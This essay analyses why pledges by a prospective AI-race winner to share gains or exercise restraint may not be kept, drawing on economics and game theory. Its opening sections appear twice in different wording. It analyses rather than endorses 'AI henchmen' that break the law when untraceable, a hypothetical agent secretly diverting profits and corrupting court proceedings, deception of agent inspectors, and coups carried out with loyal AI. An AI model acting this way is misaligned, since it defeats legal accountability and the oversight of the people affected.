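# Time inconsistency of promises made by prospective winners of the AI race

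## What a future winner of the AI race is asked to promise

Some AI companies, their leaders and some governments have pledged, or been pressed to pledge, what they will do if they win the race to build transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and the balance of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the pledges say that the winner will share the gains or will not use its power to rule everyone else. They share a problem that economists call time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce now is not the plan the winner will prefer when the time comes to act.

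OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave an early example in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It committed itself "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A young laboratory has good reasons to make such a promise, because it needs researchers to join, funders to pay and the public to tolerate the project. A company that had obtained decisive influence over AGI might no longer need any of them, and so might have little reason to keep its word, even if everyone who signed the Charter meant it.

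### The race and what winning it would mean

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an actor as racing only if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. Many American officials talk this way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as a sign of the mood. Rendall et al. do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. AI companies do not all agree about speed either. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development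 within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though a slower race can still have a winner.

The winner is whichever company, government or person ends up with decisive capability, usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it in milder terms, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Under both definitions, nobody else can constrain what the holder does. This matters for promises because someone who can still be constrained can be punished for breaking one.

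People disagree about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. Those who think it could argue that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He concludes that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing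 Second World War Marines.

The main counterargument concerns nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Patell and Guest point out that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they call it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. Against this, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to soon erase any lead.

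None of this is evidence in the ordinary sense, because no one has observed the situation. I think the analogies with swordsmen and Aztecs are weaker than they look, since neither had anything like a nuclear deterrent.

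## What a future winner of the AI race is asked to promise

Some AI companies, their leaders and some governments have made pledges, or come under pressure to make them, about what they will do if they win the race to build transformative AI. Such AI would change the economy and the balance of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of these pledges are to share the gains or not to use the power to rule everyone else. They are subject to what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce now is not the one the winner will prefer when it is time to act.

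OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It committed itself "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A young laboratory has good reasons to make such a promise, because it needs researchers to join, funders to pay and the public to tolerate the project. A company that had obtained decisive influence over AGI might no longer need any of them. It is unclear why it would then keep its word, even if everyone behind the Charter meant it.

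### The race and what winning it would mean

AI developers can compete without racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an actor as racing if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before the others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. Some American officials talk as though they are in such a race. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when describing how the idea of a race took hold. They do not think that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The companies have wavered too. Within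 nine hours in September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though a slower race can still have a winner.

The winner is whichever company, government or person gains what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. On either definition, nobody else can constrain the winner, so nobody can punish it for breaking a promise.

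Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. Those who think it could argue that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and expected the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He thinks a country three years behind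 could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

The main counterargument concerns nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest point out that this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. They say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to soon erase any lead.

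Nobody has observed this situation, so both sides argue from analogy and engineering judgment. The analogies are weaker than they look, because neither the Aztecs nor the swordsmen could have retaliated by destroying their attackers' cities. But the sceptics' case is mostly about one state dominating other nuclear powers, so it is less reassuring for people whose own government or largest company has the lead.

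The dispute matters here because a winner without a decisive advantage still needs other people. It has to buy chips, sell products and live with neighbours who, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, could resist it jointly and may eventually catch up. Others have outside leverage to the extent that the winner values their cooperation and they can withhold it if the winner breaks a promise. This leverage shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

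### Four kinds of pledge

The simplest pledge is to share wealth. Amodei and six of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their fortunes, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). Companies make broader, looser promises. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they want to accelerate the economy while "working to ensure the gains are widely shared". Under a more formal proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits.

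Unlike a pledge to donate money, a pledge not to dominate others is never completed. A government that makes it must keep it every year, under every later leader. Patell and Guest study this pledge for the United States and call it restraint, by which they mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if American AI would make it easy. The corresponding passage in the OpenAI Charter is the one about concentrated power.

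Some developers have also promised to help a rival who is ahead. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to assist another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A developer would have to keep this kind of promise when it seems likely to lose the race, but before anyone has won.

The remaining pledge is to leave the large questions of value to a shared deliberation, in which many parties decide together how to use the powers gained through AI. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be settled by democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". He and Pachocki later looked forward to a world in which "we collectively decide the path toward the future". A winner could give away half its wealth and still decide alone what kind of civilisation there will be, but this pledge would require it to give up that decision too.

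### Deliberating before, after or alongside the race

The idea of a shared deliberation on this scale owes much to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who call it the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe. It would then postpone irreversible choices and take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what is worth doing with the future. A winner who had promised a long reflection would hold enormous power, but would use it only to keep the peace until others had decided.

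Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, argues that if the winner deploys its AI first and the reflection comes later, rivals have to trust the winner's intentions just when they are most afraid. Belfield imagines a state with convincing evidence that the probability of a rival being able to deploy advanced AI within two years is above 75%. The state can acquiesce, which great powers seldom do. It can threaten sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, at the risk of a war that neither side intended. Or the two can negotiate before deployment, which Belfield tentatively considers the least bad option.

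Such an agreement would need a safety clause, which almost everyone could accept, forbidding deployment until the developer had shown that the system does what its makers intend. It would also need a clause on what the system is for, which Belfield expects to be harder to agree on. Few governments would object to drug discovery or clean energy, but research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and even asteroid deflection has military uses. Some of the work of the long reflection would therefore have to happen early, in what Belfield calls a short reflection. The scenario is deliberately stark, with one system, a sudden breakthrough and states in charge, and Belfield thinks a more gradual course is more likely. The scenario gives the deploying state no reason to honour the agreement afterwards. Belfield suggests monitoring and technical locks, but leaves open whether they would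 be enough.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes decoupling deliberation from competition so that neither has to wait for the other. Suppose that Alice and Bob are rivals who disagree about what the future should look like. Each hands the competing to AI systems that earn money for them and protect them. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think and talk at a human pace, and when they know what they want, they tell their systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. If the systems are good enough at their job, the outcome of the talking should not depend much on how the competition is going. Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they have talked it through, but that truce would have to cover economic growth as well as fighting, since growth could also leave one of them stronger.

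Christiano saw two weaknesses in this. Talking is part of deliberating, but people also use it to manipulate one another, and AI may make manipulation much more effective. The second weakness is more fundamental. As long as neither knows who will win, Alice and Bob would both like an agreement to treat each other with respect. But they talk slowly and the competition moves fast, so one of them may be vastly more powerful before they have agreed on anything, and the chance is then gone. Christiano had no real answer to this beyond some possibilities he admitted were odd.

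The software engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection, that competition may have kept human deliberation honest and that people without rivals might adopt bad ideas and never abandon them. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from avoidable failures and another 10% from harder ones. These guesses aren't based on data. Still, the disagreement would give a winner a respectable excuse to break its promise, because it could sincerely claim that the deliberation it had promised to obey was going wrong.

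### Who promises, to whom, and why beforehand

A leader, a company or a government can make these pledges, and what a pledge binds depends on who makes it. Amodei and his co-founders can give away their own fortunes, but a chief executive who promises restraint cannot bind a successor. A company's promise can outlast its executives, but it is less clear to whom the promise is made. OpenAI describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity, which has no representative body that could complain of a breach.

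A government that promises restraint is addressing rival states. Although private companies build the systems, Patell and Guest defend their focus on the American government because it can buy what the companies make and may draw closer to them. Rivals may also overestimate how closely the companies and the government are connected. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A company's promise may therefore do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has to consider what the American government would do with the same system. Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI fully "to either governments or companies" and wants checks on both.

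All these audiences want the promise before victory because they can still act on it then. An engineer can resign, a legislature can refuse permission, and a rival state may even attack first if it expects an American victory to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest stress that this danger depends on what the rival believes, so a pledge of restraint could be worth making even if a decisive strategic advantage proves impossible.

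A pledge could also weaken the motive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers in the table matters. The two philosophers go on to reject this model, but it does show what a pledge would have to achieve. Suppose A expects B to share after winning alone. If that raises A's payoff in the top right corner from 0 to above 2, A does better to hold back even when B races. If sharing would also reduce a lone winner's payoff from 4 to below 3, holding back is the better choice for both sides, whatever the other does. But the payoffs change only if each side believes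 the other's pledge. The pledge must therefore be a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept.

### Promise, contract and rule

In everyday speech, "commitment" can mean a promise, a contract or an enforced rule, which differ in what happens when someone breaks them. A person who breaks a promise loses other people's trust and may feel guilty. If a person breaks a contract, the other party can sue, as long as the terms are definite enough for a judge to apply. An enforced rule binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can act against those who break it.

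OpenAI's newest pledge is a promise in this narrow sense. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

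Similar promises can be more binding under charity law. While OpenAI was still planning its restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* explained that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue the nonprofit that controlled the company to make sure it ran the business in line with its charitable mission. The commentary warned that they might lose this power through the restructuring. In that case, they could no longer enforce the mission to benefit humanity, even if its wording stayed the same.

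Contracts and rules work only when a court or government is stronger than the party it has to restrain. A company with a decisive strategic advantage would be stronger than any court or government, and a government with one would answer to no foreign court and might ignore its own. Contracts and legal duties would then bind the winner about as weakly as its promises. The pledge would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that the winner would prefer to keep it at every later moment even if no one could force it to.

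## Why a promise worth making may not be worth keeping

A prospective winner makes a pledge to gain people's support, but decides whether to keep it only after they have given that support. Keeping the pledge can't win them over again. Economists analysed this problem in the 1970s, using the example of a government that wanted only the best for its citizens.

### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Kydland and Prescott, describes a flood plain where it would be better for society if nobody built houses. Protecting houses there is expensive, so the government would like people to believe that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are built, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So people build there, and the army's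 engineers then build the levees.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 3 to the settlers if they are safe, levees cost taxpayers 5, and an unprotected settlement would lose 10 in floods. Society gains and loses nothing if there are no houses, loses 2 if there are houses and levees, and loses 10 if there are houses but no levees. The government therefore prefers an empty plain. Once the houses exist, though, that outcome is gone, and a government that cares about its citizens will build the levees because losing 2 is better than losing 10.

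Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that later choices will follow the same principle. Building the levees is consistent. Refusing to build them is the better plan to announce, but it is inconsistent because the government will want to abandon it when the time comes. They stress that the problem is "not due to myopia". The government may weigh the entire future correctly at every step, but it can no longer influence decisions that people made earlier, when they were guessing what it would do.

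The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, points out that the argument holds even when the government and its citizens want the same things and no unexpected event upsets the plan. The winner of an AI race would be in a worse position, because it would usually also have an ordinary conflict of interest. The government on the flood plain breaks its word out of kindness, but a company that had promised to give away half its profits could break its word to keep the money.

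Kydland and Prescott's other example is closer to the AI case. Once someone has invented a new product, society gains most if everybody may copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would never protect a patent. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. In practice, governments do protect patents, partly because they have patent laws and partly because they want more inventions in the future. A winner who has promised to reward those who helped it or stood aside is like a government facing an inventor who has finished work. If the winner's AI systems can do all the inventing from then on, it has no need to encourage other inventors by keeping its promise.

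### Working backwards from the last move

The settlers on the flood plain are using what game theorists call backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what whoever makes it will prefer, and treat that choice as settled when considering the decision before it. The government decides last, and it will build levees. The settlers therefore compare a protected house, worth 3, with staying away, worth nothing.

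This reasoning rules out some outcomes that look stable at first. Suppose the settlers stay away because the government says it will let their houses flood. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. But it depends on a threat that the government would not carry out if the settlers did build. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. This equilibrium fails that standard because, once the first house is built, letting it flood is a bad choice for the government.

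The same test applies to a pledge to share after the AI race. In the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, suppose B promises to hand over 2.5 of the 4 it would get by winning alone. If A believed this promise, it would hold back. But B moves last, and by then it can get 4 by breaking the promise or 1.5 by keeping it. A expects B to break it, so A races. If A makes the same promise, B disbelieves it for the same reason. Each country ends up with 2 when both could have had 3, so each would have gained from being able to commit itself in advance.

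The argument relies on backward induction, which Kydland and Prescott note cannot start without a final period. Promises can therefore survive in relationships that have no known end. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this point to two countries that repeatedly choose whether to develop AI at a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. If the dilemma lasts for a known number of rounds, both countries speed up in every round. If it goes on indefinitely and they care enough about the future, each can hold back for fear that speeding up now will make the other speed up for good.

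Abraham and colleagues then add that AGI is a one-time event that ends the game. In each round of their model, there is some chance that nobody reaches AGI, in which case the countries earn a return on their ordinary progress. Restraint is easier to sustain when that chance is high and the prize for coming first is not too large. This helps to explain how a promise to go slowly might hold during the race, but not why anyone would keep a promise that falls due afterwards, because the threat to resume racing is gone by then. The winner would keep such a promise only if it had some other continuing relationship that it did not want to lose.

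### When a pledge enforces itself

The winner could have such a relationship with everyone else. Suppose it has pledged to give away an amount T each period. In return, the others cooperate with it, and their outside leverage, L, is what that cooperation is worth to the winner per period. If the winner breaks the pledge, it keeps T from then on, but the others find out and stop cooperating from the next period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the winner values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 100 next period is worth 90 now.

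A winner who keeps the pledge gets L − T in every period, which has a total present value of (L − T)/(1 − δ). A winner who breaks it gets L once, because the others have not yet reacted, and nothing from them afterwards. Keeping the pledge is at least as good if

(L − T)/(1 − δ) ≥ L,

which simplifies to

**T ≤ δL.**

The pledge is self-enforcing only if what the winner gives up each period to keep it is no more than the discounted value of what others can withhold. The example below uses invented figures, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a pledge of 40.

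| Others' cooperation per period (L) | Largest pledge that holds (δL) | Value of keeping the pledge of 40 | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 200 | 60 |
| 45 | 40.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 30 | 27 | −100 | 30 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −350 | 5 |

The winner keeps the pledge when cooperation is worth 60, and would have kept one as large as 54. If cooperation is worth only 5, the largest pledge it keeps is 4.5. More patience would barely raise the 4.5 limit, since even a winner that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would give up at most about 5 per period to keep something worth 5. Foresight therefore makes a winner more trustworthy only if the winner has something to lose later by breaking its pledge.

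T is how much the winner thinks it would lose by keeping its pledge, so it differs between pledges. For a pledge to give away money, T is the value the winner places on what it would otherwise have done with the money, which may be small if the winner is already immensely rich. For a pledge not to dominate others, T is the value it places on everything that domination would have brought. T could be largest for a pledge to leave the large questions to a shared deliberation, if the winner has strong views about the future and expects the deliberation to reject them.

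Keeping some promises is in the winner's own interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can only end up racing when this risk is low, but when it is high, only restraint is stable. A firm in the lead then stops at a chosen distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, because doing so serves its own interest. The same firm might therefore keep a promise to be careful even if it breaks a promise to share.

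The formula also assumes that others notice a breach quickly. If they take four periods to react instead of one, the winner keeps their cooperation for longer after cheating, and the largest pledge that holds at L = 60 falls from 54 to about 39. The pledge of 40 then fails, even though the others are as useful to the winner as before. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect during the race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

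It also matters whether everyone can see L falling in advance. Suppose they know that in ten periods the winner will no longer need anybody. In the period before that, the winner will have nothing to lose by breaking the pledge, so the others will expect to get nothing and have no reason to cooperate. That removes the winner's reason to keep the pledge one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the present. If nobody knows the date, the pledge can last longer. With L at 60 and a 20% chance in each period that the winner becomes independent, pledges of up to about 43 still hold. With a 30% chance, the limit is about 38, so the pledge of 40 fails.

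Finally, the calculation assumes that others will withhold their cooperation after a breach, even if the winner then offers them a smaller share. That assumption is doubtful, because both sides may prefer a new bargain to ending cooperation for good. If they can renegotiate, δL is only an upper limit on what the winner will give.

### How AI could shrink what others can withhold

L is large today because companies and governments depend on huge numbers of people, many of whom supply labour and the taxes on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares a state that runs on AI with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and pay less attention to citizens whose taxes they do not need. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, extends the comparison. It argues that a government that earns most of its revenue from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after people who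 are out of work.

The paper supports this by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Judging by the Gulf states, rulers who do not need to tax their subjects may still pay to keep them content. Labour is only one part of L, and the rest depends on how much trouble people can cause. The paper's remedy is to pass the tax before governments lose interest in it. This would help while the law was hard to repeal, but a government that had lost interest in the tax would have little reason to keep it.

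Trade matters more for a company, or for a country dealing with foreigners. A laboratory that buys chips abroad and sells worldwide would suffer badly from an embargo. It would suffer less if its AI could design the chips, run the factories and find substitutes for scarce materials. This part of L would probably shrink slowly, because even a very capable system needs time to build mines and power stations, and other people own much of the land.

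Armed resistance, including the possibility that a ruler's own soldiers refuse to obey, has most often restrained rulers in the past. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could seize power without human supporters by replacing their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) makes the same point about police officers and civil servants. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would currently need help from many people, some of whom would refuse. Ordinary workers could also make a coup less profitable by refusing to work. If AI replaced all these people, the leader could break a promise without anyone's help.

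The courts are the remaining check, and a winner might escape them well before it was strong enough to defy them openly. O'Keefe and colleagues use the name "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their employer and obey the law only when breaking it might get the employer into trouble. A human official who carries out an illegal order may go to prison. That threat doesn't deter an AI henchman, which will break the law if no one can trace the act to its employer.

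Cullen O'Keefe, the article's lead author, had earlier described how this could affect agreements made before AGI. Two firms, X and Y, are considering a deal to split the profits from AGI, provided that both take certain safety measures. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to make Y's shareholders rich. That agent could create a second agent to earn money in secret and send it directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y's accounts, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the court proceedings, or make them too expensive for X to pursue. X can foresee all this, so it probably won't sign the deal.

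In this example, Y can put the profits out of reach without a decisive strategic advantage, even though the state is as strong as ever and the contract is valid. A clear and legally binding pledge may therefore lose its force earlier than a comparison of military or economic power would suggest.

O'Keefe proposes that both firms use only AI agents that obey the law, and let a neutral third party inspect them. The firms would instruct these agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. In any dispute, each firm could use only AI that was equally available to the other. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to be imperfect, but to give each firm much more assurance than it would otherwise have. It would depend mostly on the inspections, and a firm that planned to cheat would also want to deceive the inspectors. Law-following agents are also less of a safeguard against a winner that can change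 the law. If a government repeals the statute that requires it to share, its agents can legally help it keep everything.

### Why a good name may not be enough

A common answer is that the winner would still care about its reputation, because it will want to make other agreements later and nobody will trust a company or government that has broken its most important promise. Economists have long debated this argument in the case of countries that borrow abroad. Creditors can rarely seize much of a foreign government's property, yet governments often repay, and one explanation is that they want to borrow again.

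Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this explanation fails for small countries under fairly general conditions. A country that defaults may never get another loan, but it can still put money in a foreign bank or buy insurance paid for in advance, so it can do better by defaulting at the right moment and saving the money it would have used for repayments.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country owes 100, the most lenders will ever allow, at 5% interest a year. An honest debtor that wants to reduce its debt by 20 pays 25 this year, including 5 in interest. A defaulter puts the 20 in a foreign account and spends the 5. Next year both need money. The honest debtor owes 80, so it pays 4 in interest and borrows 20, leaving 16 to spend. The defaulter withdraws its 20 plus 1 in interest and has 21 to spend. It is 5 better off in both years and in every later year.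 Since the honest debtor can never owe more than 100, the defaulter's account can never be overdrawn.

Bulow and Rogoff's proof also covers uncertain incomes, with insurance replacing the simple savings account. Lenders who foresee the default will not lend, so a reputation for repayment cannot support any debt. Creditors who can punish a defaulter directly, for instance by interfering with its trade, can lend up to the expected present value of those punishments. This limit is closely related to T ≤ δL, because in both cases the promise is worth only as much as the loss others can impose. Bulow and Rogoff accept that a default could damage a country's wider reputation and even start a trade war, in which case the limit would be the cost of the trade war.

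For the winner of an AI race, L should therefore count only the cooperation it cannot replace, plus what it spends replacing the rest. A winner that stops sharing has an extra 40 per period, and it can use some of that to replace the people it has offended. Suppose it loses cooperation worth 60 but can replace half of it for 10 per period. Its real loss is then 40 (the 30 it cannot replace plus the 10 it spends). The largest pledge that holds is 36, so the pledge of 40 fails even though the cooperation was worth 60.

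*Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models lending as an exchange over time without outside enforcement, and shows that borrowing and repayment can continue because every party expects to gain from the relationship. Much depends on where a defaulter can keep its savings. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the law in the investors' own countries makes them honour their contracts with the defaulter. Without such a law, the defaulter could be cheated in turn. A winner in AI could avoid this risk by investing in data centres and robots on its own territory, which makes its position more like the one Bulow and Rogoff describe, at least if it can buy or make the equipment without help.

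Some historical evidence also supports their view. They cite studies by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton, which found that poorer countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on whether they had repaid in the past, but did depend on how much they traded and on the size of their economies. This fits the idea that direct penalties matter more than reputation, but there are other possible explanations, such as that countries that trade a lot may be better able to repay.

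### If the lead is only partial

This is most worrying if L falls nearly to zero, which may not happen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries' reasons for agreeing to a moratorium on superintelligence, puts the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where coming first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

We can apply the condition to this scale by assuming that L starts at 60 and falls in proportion to the winner's advantage. With δ at 0.9, the pledge of 40 fails once the advantage passes about 0.26, but a pledge of 10 holds until about 0.81. L might not fall proportionally, and could instead stay high for a long time and then collapse. But for any steady decline, small pledges last longer than large ones. Someone who wants a promise that will hold even if the winner gains a large advantage should therefore ask for less than the winner would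 offer at the start, when promising takes little sacrifice.

Leads may also be temporary. Besides espionage, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) mentions that independent discovery and the spread of the technology could prevent a monopoly on advanced AI. A winner who expects to need others again has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Suppose L has dropped to 5 but will return to 60, and that others will never again cooperate with a winner who has broken its word. If the recovery is four periods away, keeping the pledge of 40 means giving up 400 in present value to protect cooperation worth about 406, so the winner keeps it. If it is five periods away, the cooperation is worth only about 370, so the winner breaks the pledge.

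This gives the winner a reason to prevent its rivals from ever recovering. If it can use a temporary lead to stop them from catching up, by sabotage or in the worst case by preventive war, it need not care what they will think of it later. A pledge of restraint would forbid such actions, so it has to hold while the winner's lead is greatest. Rivals have the most reason to want this pledge when they expect the lead to be nearly complete, but it is also least credible then.

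## How a promise is renegotiated once power has shifted

A winner that has come to dislike its pledge can ask the others to accept less than it promised, or it can break the pledge and then persuade them not to punish it. Either way the others consent, and may even sign an agreement, but only after the balance of power has changed.

### Reopening the terms

Suppose the winner and everyone else can produce 100 units of benefit by working together, and the winner has promised an equal split. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that, under some plausible conditions, two bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If the winner's fallback is w and the others' is r, the winner's share x makes (x − w)(100 − x − r) as large as possible, which gives

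**x = w + (100 − w − r)/2.**

Each side gets its fallback plus half of what they gain by agreeing.

| Situation | Winner's fallback | Others' fallback | Gain from agreeing | Winner gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has won | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| The winner pulls ahead but harms nobody | 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| The winner can also take what others have | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |

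The promise of 50 does not affect the calculation. Even without it, bargaining at the start would have produced an equal split. In the last row, the winner can offer 5, and the others may well "agree" because refusing would leave them with nothing. Even skilled negotiators could not get more than 10, because the winner can get 90 on its own.

Renegotiation hurts the weaker side only when refusing a new deal means the promise will be broken. If the promise were an enforceable contract, the others could turn down any new offer and collect their 50 through a court, so there would be nothing to bargain about.

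Rivals who foresee the new deal will treat the promise of 50 as worth only 5. A pledge to settle the large questions through shared deliberation could shrink in the same way. The winner might propose to consult everyone but keep the final say, and the others might accept because they would otherwise have no say.

### Waiving the penalty

The others might hope to prevent this by threatening to punish any breach. But they have to carry out the threat after the breach, when punishing may hurt them too. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied this problem with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely:

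| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The usual way to sustain cooperation is for both players to threaten to cheat for ever once either of them has cheated. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 to each player, whereas a player who cheats gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so the threat deters cheating if the players expect it to be carried out. Suppose A cheats. B can then carry out the threat and get 0 for ever, or suggest that they go back to cooperating, which is worth 20. Both prefer to go back to cooperating, and if A expects this, the threat will not deter A from cheating.

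Ray (2006) explains in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, that such threats would be believable if the players could agree on a plan and then "turn off the conversation", but they usually can't.

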